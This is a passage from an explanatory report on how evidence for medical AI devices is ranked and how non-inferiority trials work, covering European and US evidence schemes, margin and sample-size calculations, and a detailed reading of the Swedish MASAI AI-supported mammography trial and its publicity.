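The evidence for a product tends to grow after it goes on sale. Among the 85 products in both surveys, the share with no evidence fell from 61% to 19%, and the share with evidence at Level 3 or above rose from 20% to 43%. However, of the 99 new papers at Level 3 or above, 67 addressed Level 3, which concerns radiologists' diagnoses, and only ten addressed patient outcomes. Antonissen and colleagues also found that just 45% of the new papers were independent of the company selling the product.

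These surveys can make the evidence look thinner than it is. Manufacturers have to give clinical evidence to the bodies that certify their products, but the public can't see it. The 2025 survey also ended before the results of the large breast-screening trial came out. Even so, the results are not much better in a more recent survey of one use, *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening* (Antonissen, Schalekamp and colleagues, 2026). It covers 16 products that look for small growths in the lungs. Six had no peer-reviewed evidence, two reached Level 2, seven reached Level 3 and one reached Level 4. None had evidence on patient outcomes, although Germany already requires computer-assisted detection on every lung screening scan.

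Records from the United States show a similar pattern. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by 2023. Only 368 had any study details in their records, and the paper identifies six of those studies as randomised trials.

Some products do not need Level 5 evidence. Van Leeuwen and colleagues argue that accuracy may be enough if the software takes over a measurement that a radiologist would otherwise make, and that further trials might only raise its price. This is convincing when doctors already know that the measurement helps patients. Similarly, according to *Methodological challenges in appraising evidence on diagnostic testing for WHO guidelines*, a WHO panel accepted accuracy as a surrogate for patient outcomes in hepatitis B and C testing because the tests do little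 direct harm and effective treatments exist, provided that people who test positive can get care. The argument fails for unsuspected lung clots in cancer patients, because nobody is sure that treating clots that cause no symptoms does more good than harm.

The scale's main weakness is that it does not account for bias. A small, badly run study of survival counts as Level 5, while a careful accuracy study in 20 hospitals counts as Level 2. Readers therefore also need to judge the quality of each study.

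A catheter robot fits the scale only loosely because it treats patients rather than diagnosing them, but bench work clearly belongs at the bottom. The National Academies' *Assessment of Diagnostic Technology* describes technical capability as the first thing to assess in an imaging method and suggests researchers might start with cadavers.

### IDEAL and the stages of a new operation

New operations are hard to test the way researchers test drugs, because surgeons keep changing the technique while they learn it. A trial that starts too early may compare clumsy first attempts with a mature procedure, but if researchers wait too long, surgeons may already be so convinced that the new operation works that they refuse to randomise anyone.

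In 2009, a group of surgeons and research methodologists published the IDEAL framework for evaluating new operations. The name stands for idea, development, exploration, assessment and long-term study. At stage 1, a surgeon tries the operation on one patient or a few. At stage 2a, a small team refines it and reports every case, including the failures. At stage 2b, more surgeons adopt it, agree on what the operation consists of and measure how long it takes to learn. Stage 3 compares it with standard treatment, normally in a randomised trial, and at stage 4 researchers use registries to detect rare or late problems. The framework's developers later added a stage 0 for work before the first patient, which includes studies on simulators, phantoms, cadavers and animals.

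IDEAL also considers when in a treatment's development a study is done. A phantom study is the right study at stage 0, since it would be reckless to try an autonomous catheter on stroke patients without one. The problem arises only when someone uses a stage 0 result to make a stage 3 claim, such as "no worse than a specialist". The brain operation in London, which involved one patient, was at stage 1.

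AI complicates the sequence because software doesn't stabilize as a surgeon's technique does. If a catheter system received a major update mid-trial, patients treated before and after it could have had different procedures. Researchers would have to freeze the software during the trial or decide in advance which changes are small enough to allow.

### The European ranking of evidence for devices

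The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which consists of representatives of the EU member states, endorsed a ranking that explicitly includes bench tests. The ranking, in Appendix III of the guidance document MDCG 2020-6, runs roughly from strongest to weakest evidence (MDCG, 2020).

| Rank | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | High-quality clinical investigations that cover all versions, uses and patient groups |
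| 2 | High-quality clinical investigations with some gaps |
| 3 | High-quality registries and similar data collections |
| 4 | Studies with possible flaws but usable figures |
| 5 | Data from an equivalent device |
| 6 | Review of the state of the art, including data from similar devices |
| 7 | Complaints and incident reports |
| 8 | Surveys and other active monitoring after sale |
| 9 | Individual case reports |
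| 10 | Compliance with the non-clinical parts of common specifications |
| 11 | Simulated use, animal or cadaver testing by health professionals or other users |
| 12 | Preclinical and bench testing, and compliance with standards |

A report on a single patient therefore outranks any number of phantom experiments. MDCG states that rank 11 "is not clinical data", although it may help show that people can use a device properly. Rank 12 may cover properties such as mechanical strength.

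The bottom two ranks of the European ranking differ in whether a user takes part. In the study by Fischer and colleagues, 13 people worked with a robot on a printed phantom, which would count as simulated use and fall at rank 11. A test in which software steers through a phantom by itself would fall at rank 12. Phantom tests of this kind therefore rank lower the more autonomous the system is.

Unlike the Oxford table, Appendix III has no separate rank for randomised trials. Rank 1 evidence differs from rank 2 evidence in being broader. A manufacturer whose evidence does not support everything it wants to claim has to narrow the device's intended purpose. For example, a company that had tested its catheter system only in patients with fairly straight arteries might have to sell it for those patients alone.

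The ranking is a limited guide to new AI systems. MDCG wrote it for devices that already had certificates under earlier EU directives and needed to meet the Medical Device Regulation of 2017. Some of these devices had been in use for decades, which is why the ranking includes complaints and surveys. The guidance is not legally binding, and EU regulators were preparing new guidance on clinical evaluation in 2024.

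Under the European requirements, a manufacturer has to show that a device is safe, performs as intended and has an acceptable balance of benefit and risk. This includes considering alternative treatments, but Appendix III does not call for a direct comparison with them. A device could therefore meet the requirements without anyone having shown that it is non-inferior to a specialist.

### Why CORE-MD rejected a single hierarchy

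The EU also funded CORE-MD, a consortium that included medical societies and universities, to review how researchers test high-risk devices and to arrange the methods in a better hierarchy. The consortium looked at 30 regulatory guidance documents, 12 international standards and four academic consensus statements. Only two of the documents contained a hierarchy, one from the FDA and one from the Australian regulator.

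After a workshop in Brussels in November 2023, the members concluded that it was "difficult and probably unhelpful to recommend a single hierarchy". CORE-MD's *Recommendations for a hierarchy of clinical evidence for high-risk medical devices* (2024) explains that the best method depends on a device's stage of development and its purpose. For example, a large randomised trial is a poor choice for the first ten patients, but deciding whether to replace an established treatment calls for more than a case series.

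CORE-MD instead recommends study designs for four stages. Initial studies cover the first use in people. Early studies assess performance and safety and prepare for larger trials. Definitive studies test whether patients benefit, and long-term studies follow the device once it is on the market. Computer simulation, laboratory tests and animal tests come before all four, under preclinical development. The stages resemble IDEAL's because the leaders of the IDEAL collaboration helped to draft the proposal.

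The recommendations also depend on whether patients have an effective alternative. If they don't, CORE-MD would accept approval on limited evidence as long as the manufacturer must carry out further studies afterwards. A catheter robot may or may not qualify, depending on whether the hospital already has a thrombectomy team or can transfer patients to one in time.

Although the CORE-MD consortium rejected a single hierarchy, it still calls for more randomised trials of high-risk devices before approval. It says such a trial should ideally compare the device with a state-of-the-art alternative or a sham procedure, measure something that matters to patients, and have at least an 80% chance of detecting a realistic effect. People who do not know which treatment each patient received should judge the results. CORE-MD suggests running these trials inside existing patient registries to make them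 cheaper, as researchers in Uppsala did with the TASTE trial.

### Two studies under all the schemes

Two examples show how the schemes differ. In the experiment by Tian and colleagues, software steered a guidewire through a phantom about as reliably as experts did by hand. The other example is the imaginary study of mammogram software on 5,000 women at one clinic, which reached Level 2 for accuracy in the Oxford table. Some of the entries are approximate because not all the schemes were made for such studies.

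| Scheme | Phantom study of catheter steering | Accuracy study of mammogram software |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford 2011 | Level 5, as support for mechanism-based reasoning | Level 2 for accuracy, Level 5 for benefit to women |
| GRADE | No starting level; very low if treated as indirect evidence | Starts at high for accuracy; much lower for benefit |
| Fryback and Thornbury | Level 1, by analogy | Level 2 |
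| IDEAL | Stage 0 | No stage, because the program is not a procedure |
| MDCG 2020-6, Appendix III | Rank 12 | Probably rank 2, because one clinic leaves gaps |
| CORE-MD | Preclinical, before the initial stage | Early stage |

Every scheme that includes phantom studies places them last or before the first stage. The schemes' developers had different purposes, and CORE-MD did not aim to produce a ranking, so their agreement is hard to attribute to a quirk of the Oxford table.

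The Oxford table and the Fryback and Thornbury scale both put the accuracy study at Level 2, but that is second from the top in the Oxford table and second from the bottom in the Fryback and Thornbury scale. The Oxford rank reflects how well the design answers the question of accuracy, while the Fryback and Thornbury level reflects how far accuracy still is from a benefit to patients. A company could truthfully advertise "Level 2 evidence" under either scheme, and a buyer would need to ask which one it meant.

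## What a claim of non-inferiority says and what it takes to show it

A large randomised trial shows that an AI system is no worse than clinicians only if it has enough data to rule out a loss larger than the margin, which is the shortfall the researchers decided beforehand to accept. Most of the rules for showing this come from drug regulation. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) covers drugs and biological products but not devices. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) is a draft that will replace two older European texts, and its public consultation closed in May 2026. Most of the two agencies' reasoning also applies to AI, although they did not have it in mind.

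### The hypotheses

Let A be the true success rate of the AI system, C the true success rate of the clinicians, and M the margin. The two hypotheses are:

- Null hypothesis (the AI is unacceptably worse): A − C ≤ −M
- Alternative hypothesis (the AI is non-inferior): A − C > −M

An ordinary significance test assumes that the two methods do equally well. A non-inferiority test assumes that the AI is worse by the margin or more, and the researchers need data to reject that assumption. If they have too few patients, they can't reject it and so can't claim non-inferiority. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) uses the same hypotheses to compare one prediction model with another.

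Researchers calculate a 95% confidence interval for A − C and can claim non-inferiority only if the whole interval lies above −M. If the AI is worse by exactly M, they will wrongly claim non-inferiority about 2.5% of the time. A claim of equivalence is stricter, because the interval must also lie below +M.

Suppose specialists clear the blocked artery in 90% of patients, a catheter robot does so in 88%, and the margin is 10 percentage points. With 400 patients in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −6 to +2 points, so the robot is non-inferior. With 100 patients in each group and the same success rates, it runs from about −11 to +7 points, so non-inferiority has not been shown.

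### Reading the interval

The interval can fall in six positions. Aberegg, Hersh and Samore (2017), in *Empirical Consequences of Current Recommendations*, counted how often each occurred in 182 comparisons from 163 randomised non-inferiority trials published in five leading medical journals. The trials tested medical treatments generally, not AI. The examples in the table use a margin of 10 points.

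| Position of the 95% interval for new minus standard | Example | Conclusion | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly above zero | +1 to +9 | Superior, and so also non-inferior | 15% |
| Above −10 and including zero | −6 to +2 | Non-inferior | 62% |
| Wholly between −10 and zero | −8 to −1 | Non-inferior, yet statistically worse | 2% |
| Including both −10 and zero | −14 to +3 | Inconclusive | 10% |
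| Including −10 but wholly below zero | −15 to −2 | Inconclusive, yet statistically worse | 8% |
| Wholly below −10 | −20 to −12 | Inferior | 2% |

These conclusions follow CONSORT, a set of standards for reporting randomised trials. Its extension for non-inferiority trials dates from 2012, according to the EQUATOR Network's *Update to CONSORT checklist for reporting noninferiority and equivalence trials* (2013). The main standards have changed since, but the *CONSORT 2025 statement* recommends using the existing extensions until their developers have updated them to match.

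A treatment can be both non-inferior and statistically worse if the trial is precise enough to detect a loss smaller than the margin. In one breast cancer trial, targeted radiotherapy led to 0.7 percentage points more local recurrences than treating the whole breast, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 1.4 points. The whole interval was above zero but below the margin of 2.5 points, so the targeted treatment was non-inferior, though patients should still be told that it was slightly worse.

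A result can be labelled "inconclusive" despite much larger losses. A trial comparing antibiotics with surgery for appendicitis had a margin of 24 points. Antibiotics failed 27 points more often, with an interval from about 21 to 33. Because the interval included 24, the result did not count as inferior. Aberegg and colleagues object that this scheme favours new treatments. A statistically significant advantage is always labelled "superior", but in 18 comparisons a significant disadvantage was labelled "non-inferior" or "inconclusive". The objection is fair, and reporting the interval along with the label largely answers it.

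Readers should also check which confidence interval the researchers used. About a third of the trials reviewed by Aberegg and colleagues set a weaker standard than the usual two-sided 95% interval. When the reviewers recalculated the results with that interval, five conclusions changed, all becoming less favorable to the new treatment.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Many studies mistakenly conclude that an AI system and clinicians are equally good because they found no statistically significant difference between them. A study can miss a real difference because it is too small. If specialists succeed in 90% of patients and a robot in 75%, a trial with 30 patients in each group will miss the difference about two times in three. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, warns against inferring equality from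 a non-significant result and recommends setting a margin and checking the whole confidence interval against it.

The mistake appears in *AI demonstrates comparable diagnostic performance to radiologists in MRI detection*, a meta-analysis of software that looks for torn knee ligaments. It describes AI and radiologists as equally accurate, although the difference was non-significant only because the interval was very wide. The difference was 1.41 standard deviations in favour of AI, with an interval from −1.23 to 4.06, so the data are consistent with a large advantage for either.

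*AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, a systematic review, similarly lists a program as non-inferior to a radiologist in a table that gives a p-value of .10. The program correctly cleared 554 of 702 healthy cases (79%), while the radiologist cleared 612 (87%). If the two sets of readings are treated as independent, the confidence interval for the difference runs from about −12 to −4 percentage points, so the program was clearly worse on this measure. The p-value came from a test of overall accuracy, which can miss a difference in how many healthy cases are cleared. In any case, a p-value above .05 cannot establish non-inferiority.

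Equal scores do not establish non-inferiority either. The phantom experiment in which software and experts each succeeded in 29 of 30 runs would be inconclusive even with a margin of 10 percentage points.

### Choosing the margin

For drugs, the FDA starts with the whole known benefit of the standard treatment, which it calls M1. A new drug that is worse than the standard treatment by M1 may be no better than a placebo, so the margin can never be larger than M1. Doctors then judge how much of the benefit patients could reasonably lose. This smaller amount, M2, is normally the margin.

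Reteplase, a drug that dissolves clots in people having a heart attack, is an example. Earlier trials had found that an older drug, streptokinase, reduced deaths by 2.6 percentage points compared with placebo. The lower end of the 95% interval was 2.1 points, and the FDA cautiously used this figure as M1. On clinical judgement, a new drug had to keep at least half of that benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points. A trial comparing reteplase with streptokinase ruled out an increase in deaths that large, and the FDA approved reteplase.

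Keeping half the benefit is common in heart trials, but it is not always a good rule. Suppose earlier trials had shown that thrombectomy leaves at least 16 more patients in every 100 able to live independently. Half of that is 8, so a robot could pass the test while leaving nearly 8 more patients in every 100 unable to live independently. The European Medicines Agency therefore wants researchers to explain what the loss would mean for patients. It suggests asking clinical experts or patient representatives when evidence is sparse.

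AI developers and drug regulators often mean different things by non-inferiority. In the FDA guidance, a non-inferior drug is one that works, even if less well than the standard drug. The European draft calls this absolute efficacy and distinguishes it from relative efficacy, where the new treatment is not unacceptably worse than the old one. A developer who says an AI system matches clinicians is making the relative claim, and a margin that only rules out uselessness would not support it.

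A margin can also become too generous when patients or care change. In a hypothetical example from the FDA, a treatment reduces failures by a quarter, from 80% to 60%, so M1 is 20 points. If better general care later lowers the untreated failure rate to 20%, the same treatment reduces it to 15%. The benefit is then only 5 points, so a margin of 20 points would let a useless treatment pass as non-inferior. Researchers can avoid this by setting the margin as a ratio of the two failure rates, if that ratio stays stable.

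Diagnostic software rarely has an equivalent of the old placebo trials, since hardly anyone has randomised patients to have their scans read or left unread. Researchers therefore rely on judgement or precedent to set the margin. *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department*, a study of software that detects heart attacks from electrical recordings of the heart, used a margin of 5 percentage points for both sensitivity and specificity. This allows nearly five more missed heart attacks in every 100, and nearly five more false alarms in every 100 people who are not having one, although missing a heart attack is usually far worse than a false alarm.

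*CrownGen* (2025), a study of an AI system that helps design dental crowns, also used a margin of 5%, or 0.10 points on its three-point quality scale. Dental trials commonly allow 10 to 15 percentage points, but the researchers chose a stricter margin because they judged that those trials did not transfer directly to a comparison of AI-assisted and manual design. That was sensible, but it does not establish what a loss of 0.10 points would mean for a patient.

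*Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) points out that the statistical guarantee applies only to the chosen margin, even if that margin is hard to defend. A hospital that would accept a loss of no more than 3 points learns little from knowing that a program passed a test with a 10-point margin, so it needs to see the confidence interval.

Researchers often give no reason for their margin. Aberegg and colleagues found no justification in 58% of the trials they examined, and in only 25% did they find an explanation good enough for someone else to reproduce the choice. Among trials with outcomes that could be expressed as a difference in risk, the average margin was 8.7 percentage points. Where the outcome included death, the average was still 6.1 points, and the largest margin was about 19.

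### What the AI has to offer in return

People have little reason to accept a possible loss unless the new method is better in some other way. An AI system might bring treatment to hospitals without specialists, cost less or save clinicians work. In MASAI, the large randomised trial of AI-supported breast screening, the attraction was that radiologists would have less reading to do.

Such advantages need evidence too. Cardiologists developed stents that dissolve after holding an artery open, hoping patients would need blood-thinning medicines for less time and have fewer late clots. In several trials, these stents were non-inferior on early clots. According to *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, the expected advantages may not have existed, and the new stents may even have done worse. An AI reader could also fail to provide its expected advantage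 if it flagged so many harmless spots that radiologists spent longer on each scan.

Regulators disagree about whether an advantage justifies a wider margin. The FDA allows more flexibility if a drug has fewer serious side effects or another important benefit. The European Medicines Agency does not accept that researchers can widen the margin when planning a trial because they assume an advantage. It prefers that they test the advantage and weigh it against any loss afterwards. The European position seems better for AI, because how much time a system saves or how much it improves access depends heavily on how a hospital uses it. A trial could set a strict margin for missed cancers and separately test whether radiologists spend fewer hours reading.

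### How many patients a trial needs

If the AI and the clinicians have the same true success rate p, the standard formula for the number of patients in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.8416)² × 2p(1 − p) ÷ M²

The first number, 1.96, sets the risk of wrongly claiming non-inferiority at 2.5%. The second, 0.8416, gives the trial 80% power, or an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority if the two methods are equally good. With a success rate of 90% and a margin of 10 points, the calculation is 7.849 × 0.18 ÷ 0.01, or about 142 patients in each group.

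| True rate in both groups | Margin | Patients in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 90% success | 10 points | 142 |
| 90% success | 5 points | 566 |
| 2% complications | 1 point | 3,077 |
| 1% vessel perforations | 0.5 points | 6,217 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of patients needed. Rare complications require huge trials because the margin has to be small; a 5-point margin for a 2% complication rate would let the rate more than triple. The formula is only approximate for rare events, so statisticians would check the last two rows with a more exact method.

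The assumption that the two methods are equally good is optimistic. If specialists succeed in 90% of patients and the robot in 88%, the trial needs 240 patients in each group for a 10-point margin and 1,706 for a 5-point margin. The European Medicines Agency says that researchers who cannot recruit enough patients should not choose a wider margin to compensate, and should acknowledge that they cannot show non-inferiority to the expected standard.

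Diagnostic studies can often use fewer cases because the AI and the clinicians can read the same scans. The number needed then depends on how often they disagree about whether a case is positive. If they disagree on 10% of cancers and are equally sensitive overall, a 5-point margin requires about 314 cancers, far fewer than two groups of 566. But only women with cancer count towards sensitivity, so if six in every 1,000 screened women have it, the researchers would need to screen more than 52,000.

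Clustered data require a larger sample. Patients treated by the same doctor tend to have similar results, as do scans from the same machine, so each additional one adds less information. The usual approximation multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of patients per doctor and r measures how alike their results are. With 20 patients per doctor and r = 0.05, the factor is 1.95, and the 142 patients in each group become 277. Ignoring clustering makes the interval too narrow and non-inferiority too easy to claim.

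### Harms that nobody has seen yet

A small study may report that no patient suffered a perforation. The rule of three gives a quick estimate of how high the true rate could still plausibly be. If a harm has not occurred in n patients, the upper 95% limit for its true rate is about 3 ÷ n. This limit is the rate p at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no cases. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a p of roughly 3 ÷ n when n is reasonably large.

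By the rule of three, after 30 patients without a perforation, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%. After 300, it could still be 1%, which is about the rate in thrombectomy today. Even if a robot perforated vessels in exactly 1% of patients, it would have a 37% chance of treating its first 100 patients without a perforation. The rule also applies to only one group at a time, so it cannot show that the robot causes no more perforations than a specialist does.

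### What the trial cannot check for itself

If an unbiased trial finds that one treatment is better than another, the result can be interpreted without outside information. A finding that two treatments are similar is harder to interpret. It can mean that both worked or that neither did, a point included in the FDA's regulations since 1985.

The trial must therefore be able to detect a real difference, a property called assay sensitivity. Suppose radiologists and a program both find 98% of the tumours in a set of scans. If the tumours were all large and obvious, a much worse program might have scored just as well. A catheter trial that enrolled only patients with straight arteries would have the same weakness. *Through the looking glass* notes that non-inferiority trials have no internal check of assay sensitivity.

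In a drug trial, a placebo group would help show whether the trial can detect a difference between treatments, but using one is often unethical when an effective treatment exists. Researchers who study diagnostic AI could run a similar check more easily by having trainees read the same scans. If the study found no difference between trainees and specialists, it would be a poor test of the AI.

The other assumption is constancy, that the standard treatment worked about as well in the new trial as in the trials that established its benefit. The FDA gives the example of ACE inhibitors, which reduced deaths from heart failure when added to the drugs of the time. Doctors have since started using other effective drugs, so the old estimate of benefit may no longer apply. In a thrombectomy trial, the specialists might be less experienced than those in earlier trials, or the patients might arrive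 later. A robot could then match the specialists and still give patients much less benefit than thrombectomy did in the earlier trials.

The European Medicines Agency expects researchers to compare the control group's results with those of earlier trials. If specialists succeeded in 90% of patients in earlier trials but only 75% in the new one, the margin may no longer make sense. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* adds the more basic requirement that the comparison be with a well-established standard, because we would learn very little about two experimental robots by showing that one is no worse than the other.

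Careless work also makes non-inferiority easier to show. Suppose specialists succeed in 90% of patients and a robot in 80%, but staff record the result for one patient in five as if by tossing a coin. The recorded rates become 82% and 74%, and the difference shrinks from 10 points to 8. Such errors make it harder for researchers to show superiority, but they can lead a non-inferiority trial to the conclusion its researchers hope for. An unreliable reference standard can have the same effect in a study of diagnostic software.

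### When a clinician takes over from the AI

Some patients in a trial don't receive the treatment they were randomly assigned. In an intention-to-treat analysis, researchers keep all patients in their assigned groups, whatever treatment they received. In a per-protocol analysis, researchers count only the patients whose treatment followed the trial's plan.

Suppose a trial assigns 100 patients to a catheter robot. The robot clears the artery in 70 of them, and a specialist takes over for the other 30 and succeeds in 20. An intention-to-treat analysis gives the robot group a success rate of 90%, which may equal the rate in the group treated by specialists alone. A per-protocol analysis that drops the 30 takeovers gives 100%. If every takeover counts as a failure, the rate is 70%.

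The 90% figure is useful to a hospital where a specialist will always be standing by, but a hospital without one needs the 70% figure. The 100% figure is useful to neither because it excludes the patients the robot could not treat.

Statisticians have long warned that intention-to-treat analysis can make a non-inferiority trial too easy to pass. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of participants cross over to the other treatment, the chance of a false claim of non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. The usual advice has been to run a per-protocol analysis as well, on the assumption that it is stricter. Aberegg and colleagues found little support for that assumption. Of 117 comparisons with more than one analysis, only five had conclusions that differed between analyses, and the intention-to-treat analysis was stricter in four of those. Five cases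 are too few to settle which analysis is generally stricter, but they show that a per-protocol analysis is not a dependable safeguard.

The European draft instead asks researchers to define which effect they want to estimate, including how to account for patients who switch treatment. They should normally include all randomised patients and not default to per-protocol analysis. But they should not simply ignore a switch to the comparator, as was done for the 90% figure. Counting takeovers as failures seems the most honest choice for a robot that is supposed to work without a specialist.

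### Small losses that add up

A treatment that has passed a non-inferiority trial may become the standard against which researchers test the next one. If each treatment is slightly worse than the last, the losses add up, which researchers call biocreep. Suppose clinicians succeed in 90% of cases, and three successive versions of a program succeed in 87%, 84% and 81%. With a margin of 5 percentage points, each version could pass a large enough trial against the previous standard, even though the third is 9 points worse than the clinicians.

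The review of heart trials raises this concern about successive generations of stents and valves. *A victim of its own progress*, which discusses migraine drugs, recommends tying the margin to the original placebo-controlled trials, not just to the latest comparison. For AI, this would mean comparing each major version with clinicians, or at least counting the loss from the original standard.

It is less clear how often biocreep happens. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* concludes from registered and published trials that margins do not prevent an average loss of effect. In the later sample of Aberegg and colleagues, however, the average difference between new and standard treatments was close to zero, which suggests that steady decline is not inevitable. In that sample, 95 results leaned towards the new treatment and 87 towards the old. But it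 contained few small trials with large losses, possibly because some unfavourable results were never published in these journals.

### From non-inferiority to superiority

If the whole confidence interval lies above zero, the researchers have shown that the AI system is superior as well as non-inferior, because the interval also lies above −M. The FDA lets them test for both in sequence without a statistical penalty, as long as the trial has one main outcome and one version of the new treatment. The European Medicines Agency's draft requires them to plan both tests in advance and account for them in the overall testing procedure, because further tests on other outcomes can raise the risk of a false claim.

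Switching in the other direction, from superiority to non-inferiority, is much harder to justify. Suppose a company runs a trial to show that its software beats radiologists, and the resulting interval runs from −4 to +3 points. The company could then announce that a loss of 5 points would have been acceptable and declare the software non-inferior. Almost any result could pass if the margin were chosen after the fact. The European draft says that such a change is rarely acceptable, partly because the comparator and the conduct of the trial may not suit a non-inferiority claim. A company that hopes for superiority but would settle for non-inferiority has to write the margin into the protocol before it enrols the first patient.

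## Studies that can establish non-inferiority for an AI system

Sweden's MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) is the best example so far of an AI system passing a non-inferiority test in a large randomised trial. Two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram in Sweden, and the trial tested whether software could make many of the second readings unnecessary without causing more cancers to be missed.

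### The MASAI trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading, and later excluded 19 of them from the analysis. In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. At least one radiologist therefore read every mammogram in both groups.

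The main outcome in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) was the rate of interval cancers. These are breast cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. Radiologists missed some that were visible on the mammogram, while others grew quickly afterwards. The margin was 20%, so to show non-inferiority the trial had to rule out an interval cancer rate 1.2 times as high as with double reading.

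The table gives their results, together with the detection and workload figures from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper.

| Outcome | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
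| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Radiologists' reading workload | 44% lower | Baseline |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The whole interval lies below the margin of 1.20, so AI-supported screening was non-inferior. At the upper end of the interval, AI-supported screening would lead to about one additional interval cancer for every 3,200 women screened. The radiologists also had much less reading to do. The largest possible reduction was 50%, if one radiologist had read every mammogram alone.

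The trial narrowly showed non-inferiority. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the double-reading group. By the usual approximation, two more in the AI group would have pushed the upper confidence limit past 1.20 and made the result inconclusive. Equal numbers in both groups would also have been inconclusive, because with so few cancers the confidence interval would have run from about 0.74 to 1.34. If the two methods were equally good, a trial with this many interval cancers would have had less than a one-in-four chance of showing non-inferiority. Either AI-supported reading is somewhat better than double reading, or chance favored it in this trial.

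The higher detection rate makes a real advantage plausible. It also suggests that the trial had assay sensitivity, since it found a difference between the groups.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women. Detection was 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. The difference was not yet statistically significant, though it came close, and the researchers presented the result as evidence that detection had not declined.

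### The "12% reduction"

A ratio of 0.88 means the observed rate was 12% lower with AI. ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, put "12% reduction in interval cancer rate" in the headline of its 2026 announcement, *MASAI RCT*. The ASCO Post headlined its article *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*.

The confidence interval does not support these headlines, because it ranges from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The p-value was 0.41, so if AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about four times in ten. Researchers would need roughly 590,000 women in each group, about eleven times as many as MASAI had, for an 80% chance of confirming a true 12% reduction. Gommers and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design the trial to show superiority. Hall (2026) quotes this acknowledgement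 in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, below a statement that AI "facilitated a 12 percent reduction".

The claim that AI reduced aggressive cancers is also uncertain. According to The ASCO Post, Kristina Lång, the trial's corresponding author, said that AI-supported screening "led to fewer aggressive or advanced cancers" between screenings. The AI group had 43 invasive interval cancers of the more aggressive types, and the other group had 59. That is 27% fewer, but a rough 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.49 to 1.08, which does not rule out no difference. In the paper, Gommers and colleagues were more careful and presented these counts as descriptive.

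The evidence for a gain in sensitivity is statistically stronger (p = 0.031). Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total number of screen-detected and interval cancers. It can therefore rise when radiologists find more cancers at screening, even if interval cancers do not fall. If the AI group had had the same interval cancer rate as the other group, its sensitivity would still have been about 78%, so most of the gain came from additional detection at screening.

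Whether finding more cancers helps women depends on which cancers they are. Screening detected about 75 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other additional cancers might have been found at a later screening round, when treatment could have been harder, and some might never have caused harm. The European panel is optimistic because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. This is encouraging, but a slow-growing cancer that would never have harmed the woman could also fit that description.

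### What MASAI leaves open

Nobody knows yet whether AI-supported screening affects deaths from breast cancer. The interval cancer rate is only a surrogate for survival, but it is a better outcome than accuracy on stored images because a missed cancer that appears between screenings matters to the woman who has it.

The trial also covered a single round of screening at four Swedish sites, with one brand of mammography machine and one AI product. The researchers had no data on race or ethnicity. The comparison with double reading is less useful in the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. Since there is usually no second reading to eliminate, a clinic there would mainly want to know whether AI helps its radiologist find more cancers without more false alarms.

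MASAI did not test AI without radiologists either. In a news release quoted by AJMC (2026), Gommers said the results potentially justify using AI to ease radiologists' workloads, but the trial did not test letting the software clear low-risk mammograms on its own.

### What other designs can establish

MASAI took nearly five years from its first participant to the publication of its main result. Most researchers use quicker designs, which can also show non-inferiority but support narrower claims.

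| Design | Claim it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on stored cases | The software's answers are no less accurate than the clinicians' were | Whether clinicians would act on its answers |
| Reader study | Clinicians do no worse on a set of cases with AI than without | Whether this holds in ordinary work |
| Prospective paired study | AI finds no fewer cases than clinicians in the same new patients | What happens to patients when a clinic relies on AI |
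| Randomised trial with a surrogate outcome | Relying on AI does not worsen the surrogate | Whether patients are as healthy |
| Randomised trial with patient outcomes | Patients do no worse | Rare harms, other hospitals and later software |

Some of the MASAI researchers had already done a study on stored cases. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) ran the software on the earlier mammograms of 429 women who later developed interval cancers. Two radiologists judged whether each cancer had been visible and whether the software had marked the right location. Such a study can show how many missed cancers the software might have caught, but not how many false alarms it would have raised, because every woman in it had cancer. It also cannot show whether a busy radiologist would have acted on the software's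 findings.

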